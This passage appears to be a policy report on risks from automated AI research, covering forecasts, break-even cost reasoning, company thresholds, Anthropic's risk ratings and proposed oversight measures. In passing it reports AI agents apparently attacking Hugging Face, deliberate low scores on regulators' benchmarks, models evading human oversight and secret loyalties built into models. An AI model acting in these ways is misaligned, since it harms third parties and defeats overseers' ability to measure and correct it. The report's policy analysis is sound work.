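In February 2026 AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

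The results varied widely. The best score on a well-known programming test reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, far below the predicted 85. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives an overall figure of 75 percent, but seven of them concern compute, so the graders preferred to average by category.

Some of the worst marks were for how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project explained that its 2025 estimate was too high because it came before METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. One of the graders said on the blog Second Thoughts that this revised starting point accounted for most of the low mark. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which no longer looks far-fetched given later evidence. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that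 AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate by October, although the two figures measure different things.

The scenario overstates OpenBrain's lead, and this is the error that matters most for how the risks affect one another. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. The graders found a gap of zero to two months between the top American companies, and one reader objected that no company leads any more, because each is ahead in different areas. So the scenario probably exaggerates how much power one company would have and understates the pressure on American companies to race one another. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores an alternative in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by a month.

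Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their own scenario, and some of their qualitative predictions were already true when they published them. More importantly, the grades cover 2025, while the theft, sabotage and emergency powers all come in 2027. They had warned that their forecasts would be much less certain after 2026, and that the changes they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. They called 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Those estimates moved later still during 2025, then slightly earlier in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

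### What a scenario can show

Even accurate forecasts of test scores would not settle whether the rest of the story is likely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expect the same scores can still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they interpret the scores differently. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the startup Mechanize.

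Other critics reject the forecast outright. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls it "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will not be meaningfully improving itself. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the faster research at Anthropic already count against these predictions, though "scary" and "meaningfully" are vague enough to make this debatable.

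More generally, every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has 20 independent details and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 12 percent. Yet readers may find a detailed scenario more convincing than a vague warning. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agrees that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

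Misleading people is riskier when they have power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. An official could conclude from that scenario that America must race harder, although the group behind it now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Detailed scenarios can also expose gaps in a plan. Lawfare describes "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy proposal by working out in detail how it might unfold. Someone proposing a pause, for example, has to say what rivals would do in the meantime.

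Readers can also change one number in a scenario and see whether the outcome still makes sense. In the story, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, with λ at 1, if the leader paused for three months after a theft, a thief with half its compute would end up 15 months of today's progress ahead, and the leader would need another three months to catch up. If the thief had one-sixteenth of the leader's compute, its advantage would last six days. The argument against pausing is therefore much stronger in the story than it would be against a thief with so few chips.

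## Why unlikely outcomes are planned for

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* describe how the theft of a model or a race could end in disaster. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know how likely the disaster is. Forecasters have often estimated when AI will automate its own research, but rarely how likely that is to end in catastrophe.

### What people expect

In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark saw about a 30 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and about a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. Expert panels expect slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions,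 expects it in 2047.

These forecasts are about different events. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI might build its own successor well before it met that standard. Even so, the 2028 and 2050 forecasts are hard to reconcile for anyone who thinks automated research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. Clark sees unreleased systems that the panel doesn't, but he works for a company that benefits from high expectations. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

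Forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, while Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth.

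| Concern about automated AI research | Interviews that raised it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| It amplifies other risks from AI | 18 |
| Society and its rules cannot adapt in time | 17 |
| Power becomes concentrated | 6 |
| People lose their jobs or their relevance | 6 |
| Commercial pressure overrides safety | 3 |

Power concentration came up in only six interviews, although the abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. Most participants worried about speed itself, because faster progress would bring every other danger sooner.

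The sample probably overstates how worried AI researchers are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom about 86 percent did not take part. They found many of the participants through papers on self-improving AI or personal connections, although they also deliberately looked for dissenters. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers, and each group had an explanation for the other's view. One participant said that academics who raise the subject risk "being a bit of a crackpot" in colleagues' eyes, while sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors.

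The study counts worries and does not estimate probabilities. The best-known estimate of the chance of catastrophe comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the source of the 2047 and 2116 dates mentioned earlier. The median answer was a 5 to 10 percent chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That figure covers every route to disaster, not just automated research. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that its staff had no consensus on how likely the harms from automated research were, and it used the same words in August.

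### When a precaution pays

It is possible to decide on some precautions without an exact probability. Suppose a disaster would cause harm *H* and has probability *p* if nobody does anything. A safeguard costs *C* and averts a share *f* of the harm. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *pH*. With it, society pays *C* and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *f*)*H*. The safeguard is worth buying if *pfH* is larger than *C*, which means that *p* must exceed

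p* = C/(fH)

If the safeguard costs $10 billion and would avert a tenth of a $10 trillion harm, then *p\** is $10 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 1 percent. A harm of $10 trillion is realistic for a global disaster. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone between $10 trillion and $22 trillion, including the value of lost health and lives.

| Cost | Harm | Share averted | Break-even probability |
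|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 1% |
| $10 billion | $100 trillion | 10% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | 10% |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 10% | 100% |

The rule favours cheap precautions. The invented probabilities at the start of this report gave a 3.7 percent chance of catastrophe. At that probability, the $10 billion safeguard would be worth its cost if it averted a tenth of the harm, but not if it averted a hundredth. A long pause that cost the world $1 trillion in delayed benefits would have to avert far more than a tenth.

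The share averted is the hardest number to estimate, partly because it depends on what other developers do. If one company takes a precaution and its competitors don't, *f* is low. Anthropic gives essentially this reason for no longer committing on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

A company that considers only its own interests also has less reason to act than society does, because it pays the whole cost of a safeguard but would suffer only part of the harm. If it would bear 1 percent of the $10 trillion in harm, its break-even probability rises from 1 percent to 100 percent. Rules that apply to every developer can correct for this if someone enforces them.

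Irreversible harms deserve more weight because the losses continue. A harm of $500 billion a year costs $1 trillion if people can repair the damage in two years, but $10 trillion if it lasts for 20. Anthropic said in February that it was most concerned about "major, enduring changes in the global balance of power", and that far more could be at stake than in its other threat models. Economists can estimate the cost of a pandemic, but a dollar figure for a change such as a permanent dictatorship would be little more than a guess.

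### Waiting for better evidence

The break-even rule compares acting now only with never acting. It is often better to wait until the danger is clearer, even if *p* is above the break-even value.

If a disaster has a probability of 2 percent, buying the same $10 billion safeguard now averts $20 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $10 billion. In this example, a year of research would reveal whether the danger is real. There is a 1 in 5 chance that it is, in which case the probability of disaster is 10 percent. Otherwise it is zero, so the overall probability is still 2 percent. A government that waits a year buys the safeguard only if the danger is real, and then gains $90 billion. Its expected gain is a fifth of that, or $18 billion.

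But a safeguard started late may work less well. If it prevents only half as much harm, the expected gain from waiting falls to $8 billion, and acting now becomes better again. As a compromise, the government can spend $1 billion now on preparation, which lets it finish the safeguard on time for another $9 billion if the danger turns out to be real.

| Choice | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Build the safeguard now | $10 billion |
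| Wait a year; the safeguard still works fully | $18 billion |
| Wait a year; the late safeguard works half as well | $8 billion |
| Prepare now, decide in a year | $17.2 billion |

This is a good argument for preparing early without committing to everything at once. But it depends on the disaster not happening during the year and on the research giving a clear answer. Even with METR's access to Anthropic's internal data, the estimates still ranged widely.

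If a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning lasts, work on it has to start before the warning comes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Anthropic's recent history suggests a much shorter warning. In February 2026 the company said that its best model was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A safeguard that takes two years to build would have been less than half finished by then if the company had started it in February.

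Some safeguards take less time to build. On 19 February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October as the completion date, less than eight months later and almost three months ahead of schedule. Protection against the most capable spies takes years, so a long delay does more harm there.

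Another reason to prepare early is that several dangers can arrive together. Suppose three crises each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of all three happening that year is 0.1 percent. If a sudden acceleration in AI is the sole cause of all three, the chance is 10 percent. A government that can handle one crisis at a time would then face three. One participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues described automated research as "kind of like a superset worry" for this reason. Preparations that help with many emergencies, such as a trained response team, are therefore more useful than their effect on any single danger suggests.

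### Tolerable risk in nuclear power and flood defence

Governments already plan for disasters much less likely than 1 percent a year. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Its engineers also aim for core damage less than once in every 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this standard would have such an accident about once a century.

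The Dutch approach to floods is closer to the break-even rule. After the North Sea flood of 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out the height at which raising a dike further would cost as much as the flood damage it was expected to prevent. Planners chose to protect the most populous part of the coast against a water level they expected once in 10,000 years. Dutch law now also sets a goal of keeping the yearly risk of dying in a flood at or below 1 in 100,000 for anyone living behind the main defences.

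So people who think that automated research has a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe can't reasonably dismiss it as too unlikely to plan for. But nobody has data on intelligence explosions comparable to the long records of water levels that Dutch engineers can use, or to the results nuclear engineers can get by testing pumps and valves until they fail. Nuclear operators also need a regulator's approval before they start a reactor, whereas AI developers mostly set their own standards.

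The nearest equivalent in AI is Anthropic's estimate for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which thezvi quotes from its August risk report. Anthropic put the chance that any one capable group would attempt such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

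Anthropic calls this sequence "highly unlikely". Its upper estimate works out to 0.2 percent a year, 20 times the yearly chance of the water level that Dutch planners prepared for. thezvi considers several of the estimates too low, including the chance that a group would try. This disagreement is possible because Anthropic gave numbers. If a company says only that a risk is "low", nobody can tell whether it would meet a flood engineer's standard.

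### Thresholds in company policies

For automated research, developers mostly name an ability that would call for stronger safeguards rather than give probabilities, which lets them prepare now and decide later. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with two thresholds proposed by Clymer and colleagues after a workshop with 20 participants.

| Threshold | What would cross it |
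|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | AI could replace the entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress |
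| Clymer and colleagues, One | Giving up AI agents would hurt a developer more than laying off half its engineers and researchers |
| Clymer and colleagues, Two | AI could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with little compute and little human help |

Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as Clymer and colleagues quote it, emphasises that others might misuse automated research in ways that could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models.

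Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace as two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at twice the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough to count as a doubling. The company must also compare the new pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

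Doubling the pace of progress is still far from what Anthropic fears most. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report describes a year in which the combined gain is between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, that would fit about three to ten and a half years of normal progress into one. Anthropic therefore treats the doubling as an early warning.

Anthropic may already have passed the lower of the two thresholds from Clymer and colleagues. If AI makes a company's staff more than twice as productive, removing the AI would reduce output more than losing half the staff. Kwa's central guess for Anthropic was 2.5 times, though other estimates are below 2. The higher threshold is much more demanding because it requires catastrophic abilities, which Clymer and colleagues define as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of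 people. AI would have to gain these abilities with less than 100 times the compute used to train a leading model and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They say that this may never happen, and they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

It is hard to write a threshold that is both measurable and relevant. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line", the further it drifts from the danger it should represent. Companies can also revise a threshold when their models get close to it. AGORA records that under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model could meet the threshold by automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The current version requires AI to replace the whole research staff. Anthropic had good reason to make the change, since automating junior work does not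 imply an explosion, but did so as its models approached the old standard.

### Anthropic's changing ratings

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low", based on what Claude Opus 4.6 could not do. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought that three months of improvements to the model's tools would probably enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. They said it struggled with vague, week-long tasks and with changing plans when new information arrived. But Anthropic had treated a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks as proof that a model was not at entry level, and Opus 4.6 had already scored 0.613. It had also almost reached the maximum on most tasks in another set. METR did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

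By August the rating was "low", and Anthropic was less confident in it because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements. It had introduced a harder test, in which a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved. thezvi reports that the unreleased Model 2 found 62.8 percent of them, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, though it had doubts about whether they had crossed the threshold.

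Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It cited recent hacking incidents, although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The change therefore reflects less trust in the company's own reasoning as well as new evidence about the models. That seems right, since an argument deserves less confidence after incidents it didn't predict, even if it wasn't directly about them.

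On 5 November, after reading her colleagues' findings, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for automated research, according to thezvi. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

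The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The decision is also some evidence against thezvi's prediction that developers would change a threshold or find a way around it if crossing it seemed harmless. Acting on expected models gives the company more time, which is the purpose of an early warning. Anthropic still has a lot to do, because its policy recommends roughly SL4 security for models at this threshold, and its security is at or just below SL3.

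### Objections to planning for small probabilities

Under the break-even rule, a large enough imagined harm can seem to justify any expense, however unlikely the disaster. Each tenfold increase in *H* cuts the break-even probability to a tenth. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If you doubt him, he promises a larger one.

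Defenders of planning reply that the probabilities aren't tiny. The researchers in Grace's survey gave a median probability of at least 5 percent for disaster from AI in general, and nuclear regulators act on much lower probabilities. OpenAI's requirement of a plausible causal pathway also excludes invented threats. These points answer the comparison with Pascal's mugging, but they don't make the estimates reliable. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true probability is 10 percent and a 9 in 10 chance that it is 0.1 percent. The average is 1.09 percent, just above break-even in the $10 billion example, and almost all of it comes from the figure you consider unlikely. An alarming estimate can therefore determine the result of the calculation even if few people believe it.

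Enormous stakes can also justify opposite policies. Someone who fears a takeover by misaligned AI may want to pause AI development, while someone who fears permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship may want to speed it up. Both can cite a harm of almost any size, so the argument depends on how much each policy would reduce the danger. There is less evidence about that than about the danger itself.

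Precautions can also cause harm. Emergency powers meant to contain AI could help a leader seize power, and some interview participants thought that enforcing a ban on self-improving AI would probably require authoritarian control. The break-even rule can include such harm as an expected cost. If the $10 billion safeguard had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, its expected cost would rise to $60 billion and the break-even probability would rise from 1 to 6 percent. People who worry about abuse often prefer milder measures such as mandatory reporting, which almost all the participants supported. Reporting is harder to abuse, but it prevents harm only if somebody acts on the reports.

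The suspicion that companies' warnings are partly marketing is harder to dismiss. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of Anthropic's actions that don't fit its warnings, which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin put to the company. The list includes deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on automating research, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic had lost money or influence by delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Department of War.

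Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic's concern isn't only marketing, since a company that just wanted attention would have avoided most of those sacrifices, but it doesn't show that the company's estimates are right. Anthropic also has reasons to sound safe, because a "low" rating supports its conclusion that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks. In the prospectus, it has an incentive to say that research is accelerating, which investors may like to hear, and an incentive to disclose serious risks, because the law punishes companies that hide them from investors.

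Outside reviewers can correct for some of this bias. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in February and agreed with its rating in August, so it was evidently willing to disagree with the company as well as agree. But Anthropic can redact what METR publishes, and outsiders examine only what somebody asks them to. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

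## What safeguards are proposed and where they conflict

Outside reviewers can correct a company's judgment only if they can see its research, which is why many proposals start with access to information. Others would limit how fast automated research can grow, spread control over the best models, or move the work into one government project. Each of these can make at least one of the four risks worse.

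### What the law requires of internal models

Product rules usually take effect when a product reaches the market, but a company may use a model for AI research and never sell it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how American and European rules treat such models.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Both require large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review these assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every three months.

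New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, though both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also requires developers to register every two years. California has no register, but it protects employees who report problems if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, which came too late to be included in Kwon and Casper's comparison.

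Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers an internal model once its developer connects it to tools and starts using it. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't count as such research. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report only when they put a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

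These rules leave gaps. Neither state defines "extensively", so a developer could describe months of daily use as an experiment. Models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. Its abilities may be quite different by March, but the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose. Faster research would make this worse, because at ten times today's pace, the three months between reports would bring two and a half years of today's progress.

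New York can use its register to identify which developers to ask about internal models, but not to see what those developers run. Both states receive summaries rather than test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights. But its ban on models that break the rules applies only to release outside the company, so it would barely restrict a developer that planned to use its model only internally.

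Short deadlines for reporting incidents help only once the company knows what happened. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to recognise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Kwon and Casper compare the wording of the rules rather than how officials apply them, and a determined regulator may learn more by asking than the written rules guarantee.

### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

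Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports on automated research. The reports could include indicators of how much work AI does and show how a company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need the spending figures to estimate the returns to research effort. The reports could also describe how a company decides to use a model more widely internally, and what went wrong when it did.

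Because companies decide what goes into their reports, Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test models before internal deployment, or work inside some companies and supervise the research directly. They compare this to how American regulators oversee nuclear plants and national banks. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

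Stix and colleagues propose that a technical team and an oversight board within the company supervise decisions about internal deployment and enforce rules on who may use a model and for what. Before deployment, the company would share a description of the model's abilities and safeguards with cleared staff and government agencies. In return, the government might help the company get energy or better security. An internal board could act faster than a regulator, but it would be a weak check on executives who could choose or dismiss its members.

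METR spent eleven weeks embedded at Anthropic and reached an estimate that outsiders could not have made from released models. But Anthropic removed much of the best evidence before publication. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, works for a regulator and reports to it. An evaluator who can warn only the company gives it useful advice but does little to restrain it. To act as a check, evaluators need the right to report serious problems to someone outside the company, and the company must not be able to end their access for doing so.

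### Limits on pace

Visibility into automated AI research does not slow it down by itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could let a company expand its automated research only if it has adequate safeguards, such as close monitoring of the AI systems that do the work. Governments could also limit how much AI capabilities increase within a given period, or plan with data-centre operators how to pause particular research workloads in an emergency.

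A cap on capability growth would be hard to enforce because progress is hard to measure. If a law had capped progress at twice the old pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic would have been too uncertain to show whether the company had obeyed it. Companies could also deliberately score low on the benchmarks regulators used. A limit on the compute that AI researchers may use would be easier to monitor, but better software would let a company do more with the same chips.

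National limits also don't slow foreign rivals. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, points out that states may accept an international agreement only if they can tell whether the others are complying. Proposed methods for checking compliance include security features inside AI chips and separate monitoring devices attached to the chips.

*AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes such an agreement year by year. The group presents the proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group assumes that the American government makes wise decisions while other countries act as they normally would. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

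Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, describes how the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all existing chips and move them to data centres both sides could inspect. This is conceivable because few companies can make the chips and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Companies would keep developing models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when the models were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use them to work on AI safety before going further.

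AI 2040 Plan A also requires frontier companies to reveal their algorithms and give others access to their models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as a chance to learn which research is frightening and stop doing it. Companies would still keep the model weights closed, partly because a secret project could use them to start its own intelligence explosion. In the plan's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top experts, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

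Monitoring would be cheap compared with the data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten says the technology would take one to two years to get ready.

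AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Such an estimate is sensitive to λ, which in the growth model of Chan and colleagues sets how much extra AI researchers speed up research. Suppose a secret project already has a model better than top experts, but only 1.5 percent of the compute that would take it to superintelligence in two months. If λ is 1, its research is 67 times slower and it needs about 11 years. If λ is 0.5, having fewer AI researchers slows it less, and it needs only about 16 months. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow it further. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of its authors had different intuitions about secret projects and that they are still substantially uncertain.

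The agreement could also collapse. The plan would put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips abroad to keep the other from seizing them. If the destruction failed, the extra data centres would make the next race faster. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, argues that building these data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern and both the monitoring and the destruction are reliable.

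The paper considers a complete and lasting halt but predicts that it would fall apart within years or decades. It cites nuclear arms treaties, which eventually lapsed, and raises the concern that secret projects become more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. It favors using a period of cooperation to make safety research work over relying on the cooperation to last forever.

An Algorism essay on what Plan A cannot verify calls conduct, rather than technology, the plan's weakest point. Two governments might agree on what the monitoring devices recorded and still disagree about whether it broke the rules. The larger obstacle is getting them to sign at all. AI Futures Project thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind, but an American president would be giving up a lead. The group also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Plan A makes a good case that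 a verified slowdown is technically possible, but it avoids much of the political difficulty by assuming that America acts wisely.

### Dividing control over the best models

An international agreement would slow research but would not settle who controls the results within each country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers put rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments and in their model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. AI systems that do research should refuse to build secret loyalties into models or help anyone get around security. Independent groups would test whether the models follow these rules, and security would have to prevent both outsiders and senior executives from using a version without the rules.

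Auditors would look for secret loyalties by examining the model, its training data and its training code. Even if the latest model's training records looked clean, a compromised predecessor could have written some of the data, so auditors would also need to know how the company built that predecessor. Regular audits that begin before AI does most of the research would give auditors a trusted starting point.

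Forethought also wants several independent groups to have access to the same AI capabilities, so that no small group has them alone. It recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from more than one supplier and let no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. Chan and colleagues suggest giving AI tools to the branches of government that check one another, and giving citizens and civil society timely access to systems that could help them detect and contest unlawful uses. A court or a newspaper could get much of this benefit from a model that is good at examining records, even if the model can't hack or design weapons.

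These measures partly conflict with the tiered access that Stix and colleagues recommend, which limits a company's most advanced model to people who need it and perhaps have a security clearance. That would keep a dangerous model away from most employees, but the leaders whom Forethought worries about might keep their access. A company could reduce the conflict by requiring several people from different departments to approve sensitive uses, including the chief executive's, and by keeping a log that an outside auditor can read.

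### One central project

A government could instead merge the leading companies' AI research into one national project. That would end the race among American companies, which are one another's closest competitors. The project could combine their compute, protect one set of weights instead of several, and use more of its lead for safety work.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a team, separate from the people managing the risks, that would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. Another division would track rivals' progress and prepare for theft of model weights, threats of military action and attempts to seize power from within. These precautions are sensible, but the same government would appoint both the project's leaders and the people watching them.

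A central project would not necessarily be more secure. It would depend on the same foreign parts as today's data centres, including AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that moving the supply chains to America would take years. A single project would also give spies and saboteurs one target, and a successful theft could expose everything the country had developed.

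A merger's effect on the international race depends on how rivals react. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and every team's capability public, a merger that reduces five teams to two, one American and one Chinese, lowers the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. If the merger also raises enmity to 1, the risk stays at 67 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a secret national project to provoke China, so the benefit could easily disappear.

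Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against coups if they go ahead. Plan A leaves the work with several companies. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that a government that believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and that taking over the companies might be popular with voters. Even people who hope a central project never happens therefore have a reason to design safeguards for one. The case for building one is weak while companies have not tried a binding agreement on pace, because such an agreement could ease the race without merging the companies.

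### What existed by December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | State officials, who receive summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Duties began in August 2025 | EU regulators, who can request more documents |
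| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them | The evaluators, within the access a company gives them |
| White House accord | Six companies signed it on 29 September | An outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee at each company |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House of Representatives | Private verifiers with a government licence |

The one-page White House accord asks each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

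Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he signed two executive orders the same day, one telling officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and the other revamping a government website. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. The accord does cover training, so it could apply to models that a company never releases. An earlier voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June lets the government examine frontier models before public release, so a company could avoid examination by not releasing its models.

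The FRONTIER Act would be much stronger, with duties that vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The government would license competing organisations to verify companies' work and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach. Competition might improve verification methods, but it could also reward lenient verifiers if companies choose who checks them. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if the government noticed poor work before a disaster.

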